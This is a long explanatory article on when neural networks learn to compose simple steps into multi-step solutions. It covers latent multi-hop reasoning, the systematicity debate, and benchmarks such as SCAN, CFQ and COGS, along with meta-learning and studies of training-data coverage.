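# When neural networks learn to combine simple computations into multi-step solutions

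## What it means for a network to learn a multi-step solution

A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units with adjustable connections between them. It learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Networks now translate text, play board games, write code and answer questions. Much of this work takes several steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A network can get such a problem right without having learned the steps, and researchers have argued for decades about when training produces the steps and when it produces something simpler.

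### One question, three routes to the answer

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" as its running example. The correct completion, Yoko Ono, follows from two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call each fact lookup a hop. Lennon, whose name appears in neither the question nor the answer, is the bridge entity. If g takes a song to its performer and f takes a person to their spouse, the answer is f(g(Imagine)). Feeding the output of one function into the next is called composition, and a reusable step such as f or g is called a sub-computation, or module.

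A language model (a network that learns to continue text) could arrive at "Yoko Ono" by at least three routes.

The network could have answered without first identifying Lennon. If the training text contained this sentence or something close to it, the network may have memorised the question and its answer as one item. It could also treat "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation with its own list of songs and spouses, a possibility that Biran and colleagues raise.

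Or it could use a shortcut. Text about the song often mentions Ono too, so the word "Imagine" may be enough to bring up her name. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, call this a subject-object shortcut, where the answer depends only on the name in the question. In a relation-object shortcut, the answer depends only on the rest of the wording, as when a model asked for a country guesses the United States because that is so often the answer.

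Researchers can catch both by deleting part of the question. Biran and colleagues threw out every case in which a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is". Yang and colleagues also searched about 4.8 billion documents from the training text, or the nearest public substitute for it, and kept only questions where the starting name and the answer never appeared in the same document. By their analysis, 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts, so a good score on ordinary two-hop questions is weak evidence that a model takes both hops.

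The remaining route is to carry out both lookups in order, from "Imagine" to Lennon and from Lennon to Ono.

Only this last route extends to new questions. If a network that works by two lookups learns that Lennon also performed "Jealous Guy", it can name the spouse, mother or birthplace of that song's performer, because it already has those facts about Lennon. A network that memorises answers needs a new example for each question. A shortcut works for the new song only after the song and the right answer have appeared together in text, and it gives the wrong answer for the old song when the question is about the performer's mother. Two lookups also require much less storage. With a thousand songs by a hundred performers and ten questions about each performer, a network would have to memorise 10,000 answers, whereas two lookups need 1,000 facts about songs and 1,000 about people.

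Real models use a mix of these routes. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) found strong evidence of the two-lookup route for some types of relation, but only moderate evidence on average.

### How networks compute and learn

The units of a network are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on the sum, usually after a small adjustment. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output. In a feed-forward network, signals travel in only one direction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry. A recurrent network feeds some signals back into itself, which gives it a rudimentary memory of earlier input.

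Most large language models today are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and a small feed-forward network then processes the result at each position. The models that Biran and colleagues examined have between 32 and 80 layers. After one pass through all the layers, called a forward pass, the model produces one token, adds it to the sequence and runs again.

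Everything a network knows is stored in its weights, which start out random. Training sets them by gradient descent, which measures the error on some examples, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce that error, shifts all the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. The procedure reduces error without requiring the network to solve problems in steps, and on the training examples a memorised answer lowers the error just as well as one built up from simpler computations.

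The error can come from two kinds of signal. In supervised training, each example includes the desired output, such as the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, the network tries something and receives a score, called a reward. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Either signal may apply to only the final answer or to the intermediate steps as well.

Tests divide in a similar way. An in-distribution test draws its questions from the same pool as the training data, so a question may be new but its form is familiar. An out-of-distribution test deliberately uses questions that differ from that pool in some way. For example, an experimenter might train a network on questions that combine "performer" with "spouse" and "author" with "mother", but hold out all questions about a performer's mother for the test. A network that answers the held-out questions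 correctly shows compositional generalisation. SCAN, a toy language of movement commands, became the best-known test of this type.

### Three places to chain steps

A network can link its steps inside a single forward pass. In the models that Biran and colleagues studied, the bridge entity (the intermediate result) tended to appear in the early layers and the final answer only in later ones. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps fit, unless the network runs the same layers more than once. Observers also cannot see the intermediate result without special tools, which Yang and colleagues give as a safety reason for studying this form of reasoning.

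A model can carry out more steps if it writes down intermediate results. It can first write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" and then look up his spouse. Researchers call this chain of thought. The bridge entity, John Lennon, is now part of the input to the next forward pass, so the model can use all its layers again for the second lookup. The length of the chain is limited by how much text the model can write and still use correctly. If the model writes a wrong name, that name also becomes input to everything after it.

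The steps can also run through actions in an environment. A model with a search engine might look up the song, read the page, and then send a second query about Lennon. The intermediate result is then stored outside the network, in a web page, a file or the position on a game board. The environment can supply facts that the network never learned, but it can also respond unexpectedly, and some actions cannot be undone. These chains can last for hours. An agent, meaning a model that acts repeatedly towards a goal, usually depends on all three places at once, so a claim that a system "can do twenty steps" means little unless we know where the steps happen.

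Solving a multi-step problem also involves both planning, which is deciding which steps to take, and execution, which is carrying them out. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" specifies the steps: find the performer, then the spouse. "Which relative of the performer of Imagine was born in Tokyo?" requires lookups that are no harder, but the solver has to decide whether to try Lennon's parents, his children or his spouse. Long multiplication is almost entirely execution, while the difficulty in chess is in choosing a move. A wrong final answer does not show whether planning or execution failed.

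### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic case for doubting that networks compose anything. They were attacking connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a neural network, and were mainly concerned with human thought rather than machine performance.

Anyone who knows English and can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and they hold that thought has it too. Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could lack it, because they could learn any page without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn had an older argument from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences, but the argument from systematicity doesn't assume that human ability is unlimited, which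 a connectionist could deny.

If thoughts have parts, it is easy to explain why anyone who can think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John". Both thoughts combine the same parts by the same rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw nothing comparable in the networks of their day. A node that stands for one of these thoughts has no structural relation to a node that stands for the other, however the modeller labels them, and a network can have the first without the second.

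Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing in the connectionist design guarantees systematicity. They accepted that one could build a network with both nodes, and that systematicity is therefore "compatible with" the design. They also accepted that a network could implement a conventional symbol-processing machine, but they thought the explanation would then lie in the symbols. Fodor wrote a sequel with Brian McLaughlin in 1990, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as arguing that a systematic network would be a lucky accident.

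The main connectionist reply builds on a construction from Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. Smolensky represents each filler, such as John, and each role, such as the one who loves, as a pattern of numbers. He binds a filler to its role by multiplying every number in one pattern by every number in the other, then adds the bindings together to get s = Σ f ⊗ r. If the role patterns are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), a simple operation recovers who fills which role.

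Smolensky's construction answers the charge that networks cannot hold structured representations, but it leaves open whether training would ever find them. Other critics challenged the demand that an architecture guarantee systematicity. David Chalmers objected that the argument would also rule out systematic human thought, since the brain is a neural network. Several philosophers added that a symbol-processing program can also recognise "John loves Mary" and fail on "Mary loves John", if its programmer chose odd rules. This last objection seems right. If neither architecture guarantees systematicity by itself, the question becomes what else is needed.

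The dispute continues in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, where Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks have not yet met the challenge. They say that meeting it requires a training method that reliably produces compositional ability, because one systematic network would not contradict anything Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote. That is a fair reading of the original, although their new evidence comes from retesting a single published network.

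Researchers disagree about how to test for systematicity. In 1994, Robert Hadley proposed a scale. A weakly systematic learner can handle "Mary loves John" after meeting each word in the same position in other sentences. A strongly systematic learner can handle it even if "Mary" had never before been the subject of a sentence. But a learner may pass such tests without having systematic representations. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, and they borrow a warning from animal psychology. Experimenters had used a matching task to test whether animals grasp the relations "same" and "different", but some animals solved it by responding to how varied the items in each set were, which required neither concept. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers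 have to look inside a network as well as score its answers.

### Counting the combinations

A network that has seen every combination has no need to compose, but the number of combinations grows too quickly with the length of the chain for training data to cover them all. If a task chains K modules chosen from M, with repeats allowed, each of the K places can hold any of the M modules, so there are M^K possible chains. Ten modules make 100 chains of two steps, 100,000 chains of five and ten billion chains of ten. A hundred modules make ten billion chains of five steps, about twice the number of documents that Yang and colleagues searched for shortcuts.

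M^K is an upper limit, since many chains make no sense, such as one that looks up the spouse of a year. If b modules can sensibly follow each module, there are M × b^(K−1) sensible chains, and this number still grows exponentially with length when b is more than one. With a hundred modules and ten possible successors for each, there are a hundred billion ten-step chains. Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same point about language, citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are roughly as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe.

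So no training set can hold all the long combinations, while examples of the M modules are comparatively easy to obtain. A network that learns the modules and a way of chaining them could in principle handle the combinations missing from its training set. Whether it does depends partly on how much of the space the data covers and in what pattern, on the training signal, and on the architecture. Each of the next ten sections examines one case and identifies which of these conditions it varied.

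## The SCAN commands and later tests of new combinations

SCAN is a set of short English-like commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" translates to LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where the two left turns are needed to face backwards. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built the set from 13 words and 6 actions. Its grammar yields 20,910 commands, so experimenters know exactly which ones a network was trained on.

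In SCAN, "jump" and "walk" are modules, and words such as "twice" specify how to use them. One rule is translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x). A network that has learned this rule and the meaning of "jump" can translate "jump twice" without having seen an example of it.

Lake and Baroni trained pairs of recurrent networks. The first network reads a command word by word and compresses it into a list of numbers, and the second uses that list to produce the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of this design on several divisions of the same commands into training and test sets. The networks, the language and the amount of training stayed the same across these divisions, so any difference in the results had to come from which combinations were in the training set.

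### Three ways to divide the commands

In the random split, a random 80% of the commands are used for training and the rest for testing. The best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. With only 4% of the commands (about 840) in training, the score was still about 93%, but it fell to 54% with 2% and to 5% with 1%. These networks can therefore handle commands they have not seen before. But the random split does not show whether a network has learned the rules or is joining large familiar pieces. Even in the 2% sample, every test command without "and" or "after" also appeared somewhere in the training data, eight times on average, so the network often only had to join two familiar halves.

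In the length split, training covers every command that needs up to 22 actions, and the test commands need 24 to 48. For example, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" takes 25 actions, but both halves appear in training. The best network scored 20.8%, and nearly all its successes were among the shortest test sequences. A network could fail by ending its output too early, even if it interprets the command correctly, so Lake and Baroni ran the test again and forced the output to the correct length. The best score rose to 60.2%, which suggests that early stopping accounts for much of the failure. Even then, accuracy fell from 96% on sequences of 24 actions to 23% on sequences of 48. The length split shows that a network cannot extend what it has learned to longer sequences, but the test does not separate the ability to combine familiar parts from the ability to track position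 in a long output.

In the "jump" split, the training data includes "jump" only by itself, but every use of "walk", "run" and "look". The network is then tested on "jump twice", "jump around right" and all the other combinations with "jump". The best network scored 1.2%. When Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left", the best score was 90.3%. The scores differ because the left-turn action also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", which gave the network plenty of practice in using it, whereas the JUMP action occurred only as the answer to "jump". Even one of the successful networks failed on "jump right and turn left", though it handled "jump right and turn left twice".

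The "jump" split is arguably unfair, because nothing in the training data indicates that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Lake and Baroni accepted this and added some composed "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose gradually with the number added, from 38.3% with 8 to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had learned the rules should need only one or two, so the ambiguity does not fully explain the networks' poor performance on this split.

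The follow-up experiment in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoided the problem by testing only words that had already appeared in combination in training, as in "jump around right". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that recurrent networks still did not learn compositionally, and that convolutional networks (a feed-forward design) did better on SCAN but made errors that followed no rule. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) raised the opposite concern, that a network could do well on SCAN without the kind of generalisation SCAN was meant to test. They reversed the task, so that the network had to recover the command from the actions, and found that models good at SCAN were not necessarily good at the reverse.

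Vegner and colleagues place the three splits on Hadley's scale of systematicity. They suspect that the random split tests only weak systematicity. The length split requires at least a middle level, which Hadley called quasi-systematicity, where a network can also handle familiar words inside embedded clauses. The "jump" split is meant to test strong systematicity, but it has no embedded clauses. Saying that a network "solves SCAN" therefore means little without naming the split.

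### CFQ, COGS and SLOG

Each SCAN split tests one kind of novelty. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposes a numerical measure of how new a test is. It divides every example into atoms (the basic rules that generate it) and compounds (the ways those rules combine). Suppose a network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and is tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The atoms are the same in both sets, but the pairings of verb and question form are all new.

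If p_k is the share of the training data taken up by item k, and q_k its share of the test, the divergence between them is

D = 1 − Σ p_k^α q_k^(1−α).

D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. In the example, the atom divergence is 0 and the divergence of those pairings is 1. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. They use the lower value for compounds so that whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs. A compound that makes up 1% of the training data enters the sum with a factor of 0.01^0.1, or about 0.63, while one that never occurs contributes nothing.

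They then generated Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 questions with matching database queries. For example, one question is which costume designer of *E.T.* married the cinematographer of *Mannequin*. On a random split, three kinds of network, including a transformer, scored 97% to 99%. On splits with the highest possible compound divergence (about 0.7) and an atom divergence of at most 0.02, the same networks scored 15% to 19%, even with about 96,000 training examples. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy (R²), compared with 11% to 22% for length. The most common mistake was to leave out a clause.

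These scores are out of date because they come from networks that had no prior training on ordinary text. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also fell as compound divergence increased in architectures built specifically for composition. The measure remains more useful than the scores because it shows how new a test is, rather than only whether it is new.

The *COGS* (2020) benchmark uses more natural sentences, such as "A balloon was drawn by Emma", which a network must translate into logical formulas. Of its 21 types of generalisation, 18 are lexical, meaning that the test puts a familiar word in a familiar sentence frame where it never appeared during training. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three are structural. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training,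 and the test uses them as subjects.

The original transformers scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16% to 35% on the held-out types, according to the summary in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026). Those figures are out of date, at least for the lexical types. A plain transformer that Lake and Baroni trained for a 2023 experiment got 94% of the lexical cases right, and a special training method raised this to 99%. The model trained with that method got every structural case wrong.

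COGS is meant to test whether a network can work out what a sentence means, but it scores whether the network produces the exact formula. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three details in how the formulas are written that have little to do with meaning but strongly affect the results. A low score could therefore come from the notation as well as from a failure to compose.

COGS has only three structural types, so it also tests little of how models handle new sentence structures. SLOG was designed to fill this gap. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), SLOG adds 17 structural types, with 1,000 test sentences each. Some nest clauses more deeply than in training, and others move a modifying phrase from the object to the subject. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) reports that AM-Parser, a system that builds meanings from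 parts with the help of hand-written rules, scores 70.8%. Since even a system with composition built in fails on more than a quarter of SLOG, the networks' trouble with new structures is less surprising.

### Teaching a network to learn new grammars

In the experiments so far, researchers trained the network on one language and then tested it on unseen combinations in that language. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, instead gave the network a new small language to work out in every training episode. This is a form of meta-learning, which means learning how to learn.

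A program generates a new grammar for each episode. Four nonsense words each stand for a coloured circle, and three others are functions with randomly generated rules. In the grammar used for testing, "dax" is red, "lug" is blue, "fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, and "kiki" swaps the items on either side of it. So "dax fep" means red red red, and "dax kiki lug" means blue red.

The program uses the grammar to produce 14 study examples with their answers and 10 queries without them. The network receives the study examples and a query as one input and has to output the right colours. It never sees the rules. Training covers 100,000 such episodes. "Dax" may mean red in one episode and a function in the next, so memorising its meaning is useless, but a general way of working out meanings from the examples and combining them helps in every episode.

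The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and no added machinery for handling symbols. Lake and Baroni froze its weights and tested it on a grammar it had never seen. They gave the same task to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the queries correctly. The most systematic of ten trained networks answered all of them correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, and 82.4% when it sampled answers according to their probabilities.

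Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make human-like errors about as often as people did, so the closeness of 82.4% to 80.7% is less impressive than it looks. The perfect score is better evidence of what the method can do.

They also adapted the method to SCAN by shuffling the meanings of words between episodes. On the "jump" split, a standard transformer had an error rate of 99.27% with ordinary training and 0.22% with the new training. Because both models were standard transformers, the gain came mainly from the training, which suggests that the failures of 2017 were not simply due to a limit on what networks can compute.

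But the method failed completely on the SCAN length split and on the structural cases in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that it works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query is unlike any of the study examples, but not when the episode is of a quite different kind. On their own colour task, the network got 77.8% correct on sequences longer than those in the study examples, so the right kind of practice may also help networks handle greater length.

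Woydt and colleagues object that the test grammars were less new than they appeared. Lake and Baroni held out 200 grammars for validation, but 179 of them use a set of functions that had already occurred in the 100,000 training episodes, if one ignores which nonsense word carries which function. The network could have memorised these sets and learned only to match each word to its function.

Woydt and colleagues also ran the published network ten times on every query in its test episodes. In the worst episode, it got 41% right. One word in that episode doubled a colour and another tripled it. The only study example of the doubling word also contained the tripling word, and the network kept treating the doubling word as if it were the tripling word, although the study examples showed tripling clearly. For another episode, they wrote their own queries. The network mostly answered as if it grouped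 the words differently from the hidden grammar, but on a few queries where both groupings give the same answer, it gave a different one.

These are real failures, but they come from a search for the network's worst cases, so we can't infer from them how often it goes wrong. Woydt and colleagues also set a strict standard by requiring a successful system to consistently avoid errors that follow no rule. The volunteers in the original experiment made plenty of errors, though many had a recognisable pattern.

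The 2023 paper already partly answers this objection. Its best network could infer some rules it had not been trained on, and Lake and Baroni had acknowledged that the method depends on episodes similar to those in training. Whether to call this "human-like" depends partly on how far one expects people to generalise from what they have practised. The results do not establish the stronger claim that the network has a general ability to compose.

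### Behaviour and what lies behind it

Accuracy on new combinations is evidence of systematic behaviour, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about systematic representations, in which "John" contributes the same thing whether John loves someone or is loved. A network may pass a test without such representations, as some animals passed the matching task without having the concepts. Vegner and colleagues add that a network may also fail despite having them if another part of the system interferes. They count the failures on the COGS formulas as partly of this kind, because the way the dataset was built contributed to them.

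An and Du's 2026 study tries to connect the two with a single number. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure. If Φ(e) is the list of numbers by which a network represents an expression e, then the representation of a combined expression should be computable from those of its parts:

Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂) ≈ Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂).

Here ∘ combines the expressions, and a small auxiliary model learns ⋆, an operation on their representations. The homomorphism error is the average distance between the two sides. If the network's representation of "jump twice" is unrelated to its representations of "jump" and "twice", no simple operation will predict it and the error will be large.

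An and Du trained small transformers on a simplified version of SCAN and added meaningless words to the training commands. As the number of these words rose from 0 to 15, the error for modifiers such as "twice" went up from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on the test commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve relating error to accuracy across the noise levels had an R² of 0.73. When they trained the networks to keep this error low, accuracy improved (p = 0.023). Adding layers made almost no difference.

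The idea is attractive, but the target used here is a serious problem. During training, the target representation of "jump twice" is the average of the representations of "jump" and "twice", so an operation that averages its two inputs would have no error, whether or not the network had learned what "twice" does. The measure could therefore reflect how much the noise words disturb the representations rather than whether the network composes. The test commands were also longer than the training commands, so the accuracy figures partly reflect the difficulty with length that earlier experiments with SCAN had found. A convincing link between representation and behaviour would need a target taken from the network's own processing of the whole phrase.

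### Skills that a model learns from the prompt

Large language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can combine two skills learned this way. In one of its tasks, an asterisk before a pair of words means "give the opposites", so "Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after the pair means "swap the order". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor".

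They tested twelve open models on nine such combined tasks, with a prompt that mixed examples of each single skill with examples of the combination. More examples of the combination helped, but more examples of the single skills made most models worse, though one would expect them to help a system that learns the parts and puts them together. When the number of examples for each single skill rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of Llama-13B dropped by 7.5%.

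In their wrong answers, the models often carried out only one of the two skills, and the more examples they had of one skill, the more often they performed that skill alone. They seem to make these errors because they match the query to whichever examples share its symbols. When Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols in the combined examples with unrelated ones, further examples of the single skills had little effect.

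Spelling out the intermediate steps in the combined examples did not reliably help either, because a model could match a skill to the wrong step. Liu and colleagues improved performance by rewriting the single-skill examples as combined ones with a step missing and marking the gap. The models therefore struggled largely to recognise where each skill belonged, which is closer to planning than to execution.

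*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) tested language models on questions that combine several relations, such as who is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and is also Malia Obama's parent. The model has to write a database query, and the examples available to it cover smaller questions built from the same pieces. These examples contain up to 75% of the links in the full pattern in the easy version, up to 50% in the medium version and up to 25% in the hard version. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong results, fell from 0.45 on the easy version to 0.26 on the medium and 0.09 on the hard. Even when the prompt contained all the necessary pieces, no score on the easy version was above 0.57.

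Both studies are from 2025, and the twelve models that Liu and colleagues tested are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the exact scores are not a reliable guide to how those systems would perform. How the older models failed is more informative, because knowing both skills was not enough for them to combine them.

### When a combination counts as new

All these tests assume that the combination was not in the model's training data. For SCAN in 2017, Lake and Baroni could check this against a complete list of the training commands. When a language model's training data includes a large part of the web, it contains "jump" in many sentences, so the "jump" split no longer keeps combinations with that word out of training. The data may also include SCAN itself, which Lake and Baroni published online.

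Schmidt and colleagues explain why this is hard to rule out. Developers often keep their training data private, and public training data is so large that researchers can do little more than search for exact matches, which misses reworded versions of the same question. Schmidt and colleagues therefore tested only whether a model that handles the parts also handles the whole, and did not try to test whether models understand expressions they have never encountered. Yang and colleagues' search for documents that mention both the starting name and the answer goes further than matching whole sentences, but it also requires the training text or a good substitute.

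Researchers have tried to avoid this problem in two ways, each with a limitation. An and Du trained their own small models from scratch, which gave them full control over the data but leaves open whether the results hold for large models. Liu and colleagues used arbitrary symbols, such as an asterisk, whose meanings in the task a model could not have learned beforehand. But models can learn about opposites and word order from ordinary text, and their training data may include exercises that combine the two under other names.

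To certify that a combination is new, a researcher needs the training data and must also decide which differences are only changes of name. Lake and Baroni had a full record of their 100,000 training episodes, and none of their 200 validation grammars matched a training grammar. But when Woydt and colleagues ignored the labels, they found that 179 of the 200 were repeats.

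## Synthetic task families that show which combinations training must include

A researcher who generates tasks from a formula knows every combination used in training and can choose which ones to include. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, used such a family of tasks to test whether a network without components designed for composition learns to combine modules if it trains on enough combinations.

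### A teacher that mixes weight matrices

The tasks come from a "hyperteacher", a network that generates other networks. It contains M modules, each of which is a matrix of connection weights. To make a task, it takes up to K of these modules, multiplies each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, and adds them up. The sum supplies the weights of a small network that turns an input x into an output:

f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σ z_k Θ_k x).

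Θ_k is a module and z_k is its strength. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final set of weights that all the tasks share. The input and output are lists of 16 numbers. The modules are combined in parallel, so their order doesn't matter, unlike in a chain such as f(g(x)).

Another network, the student, received x and a description of the task and had to reproduce the teacher's output. The student was a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of feed-forward network, usually with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. Redhardt and colleagues kept some tasks out of training and measured how well the student did on them.

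Students did better on these held-out tasks when the family contained more tasks and when training included a larger share of them. The number of training tasks needed for a good score (an R² above 0.95, where 1 is perfect) grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. A transformer needed fewer training tasks than the perceptron. A teacher with three hidden layers made the problem noticeably harder, but more tasks still helped.

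Wider and deeper students also did better, as long as they had enough training data. This is a little surprising, because a larger network has more room to memorise the training tasks one by one.

The form of the task description had little effect on held-out R². With 16 modules and up to three per task, R² was 1.00 when the description was the list of strengths itself or an instruction in words, and 0.97 when it was only example inputs and outputs. Some of the less direct descriptions required a larger student.

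Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a compact solution exists. If the modules' weights are bounded and the teacher's other dimensions are fixed, some ReLU network with on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons reproduces every task to within an error of ε.

The proof builds this network layer by layer. The first layer adds up the chosen modules, which takes a number of neurons proportional to M. The network then has to multiply each of the resulting weights by an input number, and ReLU units cannot multiply exactly. But ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, so the network only needs to approximate squaring, which ReLU units can do by joining short straight lines. With n lines between 0 and 1, the approximation differs from the curve by at most 1/(4n²). The number of lines needed for an error of ε therefore grows as 1/√ε, so making the error 100 times smaller takes ten times as many lines.

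This requires far less than memorising would. Going from 16 modules to 32 raises the number of three-module combinations from 560 to 4,960, but only doubles the M in the formula.

However, the theorem is only about what a network can represent, and gradient descent might never find this solution. Redhardt and colleagues say it is an open question under what conditions gradient descent would find it. They suspect that gradient descent favours simple solutions, which would fit their experiments, but the theorem does not prove this.

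### Compositional and connected support

No learner can succeed if a module never appears in training, because the learner cannot find out what that module does. A training set has compositional support if every module appears in it at least once.

A set of training tasks has connected support if, in addition, no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest. This means that if we draw a line between every two training tasks that share a module, the lines join all the tasks together.

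A small example shows why compositional support is not enough. Suppose there are four modules, A, B, C and D, and training only combines A with B and C with D. Each module consists of two weights, one for each of two hidden units, and the output is the sum of the two units after ReLU. The first teacher has A = (2, −1), B = (1, −1), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, 3). The second teacher has the same A and B, but C = (2, −1) and D = (3, −1). For an input of 1 and full strength, the grid gives the first teacher's output and then the second's.

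| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 and 3 (training) | 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| **B** | | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| **C** | | | 5 and 5 (training) |

The two teachers produce the same outputs on both training tasks, whatever the input. The second teacher only swaps the roles of the two hidden units in C and D, which doesn't change C + D because the output adds the units together. But the teachers' outputs differ on all four mixed tasks. Even if a student fits the training data perfectly, that data can't determine which teacher produced it. Adding a single training task that combines A with D would distinguish the two teachers.

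Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) gave an example of such a task family in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, for student networks built like the teacher network. Redhardt and colleagues extended the result to students of any design.

They also tested several patterns of training data. Leaving out one module hurt performance on new combinations, and so did splitting the modules into two groups that never mixed. Students did fine when every training task had to include at least one of a few popular modules, but performance dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare, with most of them in just one training combination each.

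So one module can be far more common than the others without doing harm, as long as every module appears often enough. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can easily memorise whatever it needs for a module that appears only a few times in training. In SCAN's "jump" split, "jump" appears only by itself in training, which resembles disconnected support.

### More pictures or more combinations

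*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) seems to contradict the claim that scaling works. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained image classifiers from scratch to name two properties of a picture, such as its colour and shape. Each property has n possible values, which gives n × n combinations, and each value appears in k of them during training.

With n = 3 and k = 2, training covers six of the nine combinations. The classifiers scored close to 100% on these combinations, but their accuracy dropped by between 27% and 95% on the others. In each dataset, accuracy on at least one property dropped much less, by between 3% and 17%. Uselis and colleagues chose the version of each network that scored best on the test itself, so the drops would probably be larger in practice.

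Accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% with four times as many training pictures. But this experiment used k = 1, so no two training combinations shared a value and the support was disconnected. For example, every red object might be a square and every square red. A network can then name the shape from the colour alone, and training on more pictures of red squares will never correct this.

When Uselis and colleagues added new combinations instead, accuracy on those still missing from training rose. It passed 90% on most of the datasets once training covered at least three quarters of the grid. This part of the disagreement is therefore about data diversity. Redhardt and colleagues added more distinct tasks, whereas the unsuccessful vision experiment added more examples of the same few combinations.

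Still, connected support cannot explain why training had to include three quarters of the grid. The training data for n = 3 and k = 2 is connected, but the classifiers did badly on the other three combinations.

Whether a model handles a new combination may depend partly on how much that combination overlaps with the training data. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models to study this in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. If the test is a small blue cube, training might include small blue spheres, small red cubes and large blue cubes, so that every pair of the cube's properties has appeared together. A harder test also leaves some of those pairs out of training. With the amount and variety of training data held fixed, accuracy mostly rose with the overlap.

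The hyperteacher tests were probably easier in this respect. With 16 modules and three in each task, each pair of modules belongs to 14 triples. Even if a random split removed half of all triples from training, a given pair would be missing in only about one in 16,000 splits. In the two-property grid, by contrast, every test pair is absent from training.

The tasks also differ in what the network has to work out. A hyperteacher student usually receives a description of the modules, while an image classifier has to learn colour and shape from pixels.

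### Reading the parts inside a network

Redhardt and colleagues also checked whether their students represented the parts of a task separately. They fitted a linear decoder on the training tasks to predict the strength of each module from a weighted sum of the activity in a hidden layer, then tested it on the held-out tasks.

In students that generalised well, the decoder's R² was between 0.90 and 0.99, even when the description consisted of examples, from which a linear decoder could not recover the strengths directly. These students had apparently converted the examples into something close to the list of modules. In students that failed, this information could fade in the deeper layers even when the input contained the list itself. The measure also correlated with how often four image generators successfully put several requested concepts into one picture.

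Uselis and colleagues found that decoding alone was a poor guide to whether a network could handle combinations missing from its training. A decoder could identify both properties once training covered about a quarter of the grid, well before the networks handled missing combinations reliably. This finding is compatible with the hyperteacher result because Uselis and colleagues trained their decoder on every combination, including those missing from the network's own training. The hyperteacher decoder faced a stricter test because it had to handle new combinations itself.

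Uselis and colleagues think that representations need to be additive, so that a network's representation of a red square is its representation of "red" plus its representation of "square". If so, the network can work out a blue square from three other combinations:

u(blue, square) = u(blue, circle) + u(red, square) − u(red, circle).

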